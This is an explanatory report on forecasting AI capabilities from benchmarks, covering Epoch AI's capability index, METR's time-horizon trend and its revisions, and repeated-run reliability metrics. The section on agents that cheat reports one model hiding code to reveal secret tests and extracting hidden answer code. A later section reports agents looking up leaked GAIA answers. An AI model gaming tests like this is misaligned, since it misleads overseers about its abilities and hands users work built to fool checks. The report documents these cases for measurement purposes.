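The main limitation Pimpale and colleagues had identified was that their method did not account for inference scaling, in which a model performs better by using more computation when it answers, for example by reasoning at length. OpenAI's o1 had recently introduced this approach, and nearly all of their data came from older kinds of model, so they warned that the forecasts might be too low. They also listed their limited effort to elicit the models' best performance, the small number of frontier models and the narrow range of benchmarks. An Elo rating also has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, which changes as new ones join.

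The results for Cybench and RE-Bench fit the warning, but the result for SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high, does not. Faulty questions may be one cause, though Epoch AI doubts that they held scores down to 80%, because separate analyses estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. In Epoch's own runs, the models together solved 87% of the problems at least once. Pimpale and colleagues happened to predict the same score for a single agent, which would have had to solve as many problems as all those models combined.

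A forecaster who uses this method should expect errors of this size, which are similar to the 9.5 points in the backtest. Some of the forecasts were too high and others too low.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark tends to run out soon after its trend becomes clear. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deal with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

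score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α a slope. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model then goes from solving few of them to solving most of them over a short range of capability.

Benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, and both slopes are 1. The formula puts the model 2.2 units above the easy benchmark and 2.2 below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 4.4 units apart. An old model that scores 50% on the easy benchmark is then 4.4 units below a new model that scores 50% on the hard one, even though the two models never took the same test.

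A model that scores near the top of one benchmark can still score low on a harder one. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 1% on a harder set modelled on a mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition set but 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. GSM8K could not have measured the progress between these two models because GPT-4 was already near the top score.

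Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A standard fitting program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Only differences between values on the resulting scale have meaning. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

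The fit doesn't use dates, yet frontier capability rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 0.84 units, or 20 ECI points, so the forecast is a rise of about 13 ECI points a year.

The researchers call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. They found that the same method, applied in September 2024 just as the first reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall, but several curves that bend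 upward did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data how fast progress will be.

Ho and colleagues' line was close at first. It implies an ECI of about 161 for June 2026, and Epoch AI gave that month's best model, Claude Fable 5, a score of 162.5. In November, Epoch's newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, while the line implies about 166 for that month, so the frontier was roughly seven months ahead of the forecast. Epoch's more recent trend for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year. Using data from 1 September, it projected 168 for the second week of November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The new record of 174 was just below the top of that interval.

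Some of the excess may come from changes in the scale. Globaia, a site that charts the index, notes that Epoch refits it as results come in and that older scores can shift by a few points. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in an earlier Epoch analysis and 169 in the November newsletter. If refitting raised all the top scores by three points, Fable 5.2 would be at about 171 on the September scale, above the trend but well inside the interval.

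A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. Ho and colleagues accept that capability isn't really one number, and they suggest that extrapolating a benchmark directly may work better when it has an unusual profile. The overall score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without any change in the models.

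### A benchmark that lasted fourteen months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% at its launch in September 2026, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%. Epoch revised the problem set between those dates, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a revision can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

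An S-curve through these two scores takes about nine months to climb from 10% to 90%. Tier 4 gave forecasters a good measure of progress only during roughly that period, because AI systems had solved just a few of its problems before then and had almost none left to solve afterwards.

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues ranked Tier 4 among the hardest benchmarks in their data. They estimated that the hardest ones were still well beyond the best models, but cautioned that such estimates were probably too high. A forecaster who took the estimate at face value would have expected Tier 4 to last much longer than it did. The index can extend a trend past a saturated benchmark only if testers keep adding harder ones, and the first scores on those will again come from the flat, uninformative bottom of the curve.

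### What the scores leave out

All of these methods assume that a score means the same thing from one model to the next. Contamination breaks that assumption: test problems or their solutions get into a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench Verified is exposed to this because its problems and their fixes come from public projects. If a model can solve 60% of new problems and has memorized the fixes to a quarter of the test, it will score 70%. A forecaster who compares it with an older, uncontaminated model that scored 60% will mistake the ten-point difference for progress. Test-makers can guard against this by keeping problems private or writing new ones after a model's training has ended.

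Developers can also raise a score legitimately by working on the skills a benchmark tests. Epoch AI notes that many labs optimize for SWE-bench Verified, and that some people's job is to raise its score. The model does get better at fixing that kind of bug, but its score becomes a worse guide to its other abilities.

Selective reporting also distorts the record. Developers choose which results to announce, and a leaderboard keeps the best of many attempts, often made with different scaffolds. The high-elicitation forecasts use such data, and the ECI includes some scores that developers reported themselves. The best published score can also understate what models can do. Some forecasters expected labs not to publish high Cybench scores, since skill at hacking would bring scrutiny. On RE-Bench, Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten the 1.13 if anyone had tested them.

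The gap that is hardest to correct for comes from the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers favor tasks that a program can grade, and Pimpale and colleagues chose benchmarks partly because their solutions were easy to verify. Developers can use the same kind of automatic grading in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, so the tasks that are easiest to measure are also among the easiest to improve on.

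There is some evidence that this has affected the trend. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that Epoch says recent training has not focused on. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But if the pattern is real, a forecast based on the ECI will be too optimistic about work that is hard to check.

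Even benchmarks of research tasks can be tidier than real research. RE-Bench problems give quick, clear feedback and seldom require an agent to work on several tasks at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the ECI on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees.

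## Measuring agents by the length of task they complete

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an ECI score because its unit is hours of skilled human work. A manager can't tell from an ECI of 174 which jobs an agent could take over. Forecasters rely heavily on the time horizon. *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article critical of the measure, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

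### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each must be self-contained, with instructions a newcomer can follow and a result a program can score. The easiest, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. Lee describes two of the hardest. Writing special code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trades takes a programmer about eight hours. Repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curves despite slipping wheels takes about 30 hours.

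METR then pays professionals in the relevant field, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times its own testers needed when they checked the task.

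To test an agent, METR puts a model in a scaffold and fixes obvious problems using a small practice set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, for roughly a thousand runs in total, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Each run is a success or a failure on a task with a known human time t. METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

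S(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here S(t) is the predicted success rate and σ is the same S-shaped function that forecasters fit to benchmark scores. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β), whether from one hour to two or from four to eight.

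Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, which implies a β of about 0.57. With that β, GPT-5 would complete 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 24% of tasks four times as long. Under the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, those figures would be 25% and 6%.

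Finally, to find the trend, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draws a straight line through them, which means a constant doubling time. In its 2025 paper, METR also tried a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted much worse. It rejected an S-curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, tiny differences between measurements would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

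### What a two-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages. An agent could also run all night on a task that takes a person 20 minutes and still fail. So we can't infer an agent's time horizon from a developer's report that it ran for 30 hours without help.

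METR corrects this misreading in the first answer on its question page. In January 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa also published a note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. According to METR's *Notes*, it responds to misinterpretations of the work and explains the work's limitations and core finding.

Repeating a task doesn't make it longer either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR wants tasks that people couldn't split up so easily.

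METR also takes its times from people who are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take a professional who already knew the project. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do an experienced employee's day of work, even half the time. Nearly all the tasks also involve computing. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

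### How the doubling time fell

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over that period, the best models went from completing tasks of a couple of seconds to tasks of about an hour. METR later added models released up to November 2025, and the same method gave a doubling time of 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, revised the set of tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could cheat on them too easily. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again. These are some of the results, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

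| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimated task lengths fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original tasks to 131 days on the new ones, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

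The new tasks account for only around half of the change in doubling time, which people often describe as a drop from seven months to about four. Leaving out models from before 2023 had already reduced the doubling time on the original tasks from 196 days to 165. Starting in 2024 reduces it further, to 89 days on the new tasks. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should therefore also give the starting year.

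METR changed its testing software at the same time, but attributes most of the differences to the tasks and chance. It considers the new set better, though it says the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

The estimates became less stable as models solved more of the tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. METR (2026) reported that the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, a drop the correction could account for. By May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

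In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest model, 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a limit to what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper bound. METR judged the model roughly on trend, but needed further information from Anthropic to do so.

METR replaced its outdated measure in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, or about three and a half eight-hour days, on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a secondhand figure of "about a work week", which would be nearly 50% longer.

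### A projection over 20 months

In March 2025 the best measured horizon was about an hour. A forecaster who wanted a figure for November 2026, 20 months later, only had to choose a doubling time d, in months. The projected horizon in hours is 2^(20/d):

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

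The measured value was 27 hours. The forecast from a seven-month doubling time, METR's headline result at the time, was too low by a factor of almost four. Growth from 1 hour to 27 is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The 131-day doubling time that METR published in January 2026 would have given 25 hours. But the ends of its interval, 107 and 161 days, would have given 52 and 14 hours, so the close match was partly luck.

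The 3.6-month doubling time published with the 27-hour figure gives a projection of 47 hours. The two figures can differ because the doubling time comes from the slope of a line through many models, while the projection starts from one model, whose horizon is uncertain. That model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a horizon of about one hour, with a METR interval of 32 to 106 minutes. With a four-month doubling time, that interval gives projections from 17 to 57 hours.

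The one-hour figure also comes from METR's earlier tasks and the 27-hour November figure from its new ones, so some of the difference may reflect the tasks and not the models. This effect can be large. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in January 2026, though the model had not changed. If the new tasks raised the November figure by the same factor, the horizon on the earlier tasks would be about 17 hours, and the doubling time since March 2025 would be 4.9 months. If they lowered it by that factor, the horizon would be 42 hours and the doubling time 3.7 months.

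Running the 2025 model on the November tasks would not show how far its abilities fall short of them, because a model with a one-hour horizon would fail nearly all tasks that take a person several days. METR has to compare old and new models indirectly, using tasks of intermediate length and the models released in between, and each step in the comparison adds some error.

Forecasters who don't specify the set of tasks have to allow for a shift of this size. The choice of doubling time matters more in longer forecasts. Projections that use doubling times of 3.6 and 4 months differ by a factor of about 1.5 after 20 months and 2.2 after 40.

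### Tasks that call for judgment

The 27-hour figure applies to work that a program can check, which is also the easiest work to train models on. By contrast, it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was the right choice. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgment.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR staff considered none of the designs useful. But the ratings had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

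In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The test is a dataset of conceptual arguments that already have ratings. Testers can compare a model's scores with these ratings, but the ratings are opinions, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right.

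METR also found weak judgment in June, when Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize on an open-ended research task. The same model solved software tasks that no earlier public model had solved. This gap matters for reliability because an agent that picks the wrong goal can carry out every later step correctly and still produce something useless.

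Models have made some progress on judgment, moving up METR's scale within a year. But METR has only a few tasks of this type and rates performance on them in words, so nobody can calculate a doubling time. The step from "borderline" to plainly useful could take three months or three years. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said the shortfall did not surprise him.

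### Few long tasks and wide intervals

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Time Horizon 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range spans about 16 months of progress. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

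Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise. After METR doubled the number of long tasks in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do it. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. If models' horizons double every four months, a new set of tasks can become too short to measure them before METR has finished timing it.

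The wide intervals weaken the trend less than they weaken any single estimate. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks at random and refitting the curve, so they mostly reflect the chance that it happened to choose unusually easy or hard tasks. Such a choice affects all models tested on the same tasks, often in the same direction, so two models can have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better. The trend also draws on many models, so an error in one model's estimate has a limited effect, unless that model is the latest and forecasters treat its result as a sign of acceleration.

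### Uncertain human times

In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. If an expert guesses that a task takes 40 hours and it takes 20, every model that solves the task looks more capable than it is.

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on LessWrong in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this assumption matters. The reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts behind many of these times, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

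The horizons themselves were much less certain. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who failed would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so the true times are likely to be longer than METR's. METR also cautions that a professional familiar with the project would be faster, which would shorten the times, but that caveat concerns whether a newcomer is the right person to compare with, not how long a newcomer takes.

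Such errors don't change the doubling time. If every human time is too short by half, correcting the times doubles every horizon, which moves the line on a logarithmic chart up without making it steeper. In a forecast of when agents will reach a 100-hour horizon, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace, which is modest compared with the other errors in such a forecast.

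However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not rule out. Those people would have finished faster than a typical professional, so METR would be understating horizons most for the newest models, and true progress would be faster than it looks. If the times for the longest tasks were instead overestimated, true progress would be slower than it looks.

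Even if human times were measured perfectly, METR's curve would still assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

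GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes by December 2024. The leading models crossed the flat stretch in under two years, which may explain part of the faster growth that METR measured from 2023 on. The flat stretch can't explain growth since then, because newer models are well past 30 minutes. Fithian recommends that testers publish plots of how well human time matches AI difficulty alongside any horizon, especially when they add longer tasks.

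### Agents that cheat on the test

An agent can pass a task by exploiting a fault in the test, which is called reward hacking. METR (2026) observed this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard simple scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

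METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people then review them. METR must still decide how to count the runs with cheating. Counting them as failures lowers the model's horizon, even if it could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes raises the horizon for a skill the model did not show. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on this choice and on how much of the cheating METR had caught. METR adds that prompt wording may also affect how often a model cheats.

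Cheating runs count as failures in a forecast of reliability, though someone forecasting raw capability could argue for leaving them out. A company that asks for working software and gets a program built to fool its tests has not received what it asked for, and may not find out until later.

### Tasks cleaner than real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, a fixed goal and an automatic score. Lee points out that in most jobs, tasks depend on one another and on other people, goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. These complications grow with the length of the task, so a 20-minute task at work may look a lot like a METR task, but a month-long project rarely does.

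METR's own research supports the objection. In its 2025 paper, agents did worse on messier tasks, and Transformer notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs.

The best reply is that a measure can overstate the length of task agents can complete and still get the growth rate right. Suppose horizons on messy work are ten times shorter than on METR's tasks but double at the same rate. Agents would then reach any given length on messy work 3.3 doublings later, which is only a year at 3.6 months per doubling. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which gives this some support, but those trends also come from benchmarks and reflect many of the same training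 methods. If agents improve faster on checkable work than on messy work, the delay will grow. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that this is already happening.

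## Repeated-run tests of consistency and robustness

METR runs each task six times but pools those runs into a single success rate to calculate a time horizon. Researchers have to compare individual runs to find out whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. They give the agent the same task many times, reword the request or make a tool fail partway through.

### Simulated customers

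Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, their 2024 customer-service benchmark, for this kind of comparison. A second language model plays the customer, with private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A customer returning a keyboard might not know the order number, or might ask for a refund the policy forbids, so the agent has to ask questions, look up records and sometimes refuse.

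The simulated customer words the same request differently in each run. GPT-4o completed 61% of requests on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight, so it sometimes failed even on requests it usually handled well. Some of those failures may have been caused by the simulated customer, which is also a language model and can forget its instructions.

An agent's average success rate doesn't determine how quickly pass^k (success on all k attempts) falls as k grows. Both of these agents succeed 75% of the time:

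| | 75% on every task | 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| Pass^4 | 32% | 53% |
| Pass^8 | 10% | 50% |

The uniform agent's pass^4 is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The uneven agent's is the average of 1 and 0.5⁴, or about 53%, and it never drops below 50% however many attempts are required, because the agent always succeeds on half the tasks.

### Twelve metrics

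Pass^k covers only one kind of reliability. In a February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure all four of their dimensions in 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

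Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then tested it with five rewordings of each instruction, with tool and login faults injected at a rate of 20%, and with changed names and data formats in its tools. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model checked the transcripts for broken rules. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *New Paper*, their explanation for a general audience, that this took 500 benchmark runs in all.

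The twelve metrics all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Dimension | Metric | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How far repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure |
| | Action mix | How similar the proportions of each type of action are between runs |
| | Action order | How few edits would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
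| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats and names, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
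| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score of the stated confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the worst violation is, on average, in tasks that have one |

Action order matters because something may interrupt an agent halfway. For example, an agent may charge a customer's card before checking that the item is in stock in some runs, and after checking in others. Both orders give the same result if nothing interrupts the agent.

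Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier metric. The researchers report safety separately because, if it were included, an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks would still get a high average, which they think it shouldn't.

### More accurate, slightly more reliable

Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

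Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when researchers reworded the instructions. This happened more on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different web search, than on τ-bench, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

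Newer models, especially Claude models, estimated their overall success rate better than older ones, but were not reliably better at identifying which tasks they had failed. This second ability, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench and mostly got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most agents' stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

The final version of the paper covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, says all the new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Four of the tracker's 15 agents show how differently the metrics can behave:

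| Rank by reliability | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Brier metric | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 7th | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 15th | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The tracker doesn't list pass^k, but outcome consistency makes it possible to work out pass^2. With five runs per task,

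pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

The top-ranked agent's pass^2 is then about 69%, 5 points below its accuracy. If it had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^2 would be 56%. The seventh-ranked agent has an accuracy of 50% and a pass^2 of 36%. So the best agents in this test resemble the uneven agent more than the uniform one, because their failures are mostly concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-5's were in METR's tests.

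### A faulty formula and leaked answers

These consistency scores can't be compared with those in the preprint, which used an incorrect formula for outcome consistency. The formula compared the variance of a task's results with the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. For pass/fail results these are essentially the same quantity, so every task with mixed results scored zero. In effect, the metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

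After several readers pointed out the problem, the researchers switched to (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36 instead of 0. The preprint's scores ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75, and the tracker's range from 0.55 to 0.87. Newer models account for some of that increase, but much of it would have appeared with the same agents.

The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, and file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents went directly to a website that hosts copies of the answers. Such leaks can raise both accuracy and consistency, since an agent that looks up the answer gets it right every time.

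Another fault, a missing software component, made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. This lowered accuracy but would have raised consistency too, because five failures in a row count as perfect agreement. Princeton University reports that the general trend held after all these corrections.

### How far the lag depends on the metrics

The researchers designed their metrics so that better accuracy would not automatically improve reliability. In the tracker's data, however, the two correlate at about 0.92 across the 15 agents. Reliable agents might tend to be accurate, but part of the correlation is built into the metrics.

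The Brier metric is the clearest case of a score that can rise with accuracy alone. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task. If its accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, its Brier metric rises from 0.43 to 0.83, even though the agent is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. This metric accounts for about three quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the first and last agents in the tracker.

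The corrected outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, because the results of an agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails can't vary much between runs. The least accurate agent in the tracker fails 83% of the time and has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

If higher accuracy automatically raises the index, and the index still rose only slightly, the parts of reliability that don't depend on accuracy may have improved even less. The best evidence is discrimination, which compares an agent's confidence when it succeeds with its confidence when it fails, so a higher success rate doesn't raise it by itself. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.54, and guessing would score 0.5. A company using that agent could barely tell from the agent's stated confidence which fifth of its work to check.

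Other features of the index make progress look slower than it is. Robustness makes up a third of the index, and all 15 agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, so even perfect robustness would add little. Accuracy and reliability are also on different scales, which makes the lag in reliability look larger. From the last agent to the first, accuracy rises by 58 points and reliability by 18. But the failure rate falls by a factor of 3.3, from 83% to 25%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by a factor of 2.4, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still lags when measured this way, but by much less. This comparison is between agents, not years, so it illustrates the problem of scale but doesn't give a rate of progress.

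Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can still be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Extending their straight-line trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years. They don't believe that forecast, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would no longer be a separate problem if accuracy were high enough. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They are right that the straight line is a poor basis for a forecast, but they didn't measure whether later gains are as hard as they expect.

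### Few generations and two benchmarks

The final paper covers about two years, with roughly five models from each of three developers. That is enough data to show that reliability didn't jump along with accuracy, but too little to show whether progress has recently sped up. Several of the models are small, cheap versions released alongside stronger ones, which makes the trend by release date noisier. The newest models in the paper predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the tracker had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. A forecaster in December 2026 has to assume that the pattern continued through at least two more rounds of releases.

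The small number of tasks makes the scores more uncertain. If an agent always passes or always fails each of the 26 τ-bench tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points, and running each task more times won't reduce it. Comparisons between agents are somewhat less affected because every agent faces the same tasks.

More important, reliability improved moderately on one benchmark and hardly at all on the other, so their average may not describe other kinds of work. Calibration also differed. Nearly all the agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench, but the Claude models were well calibrated on GAIA.

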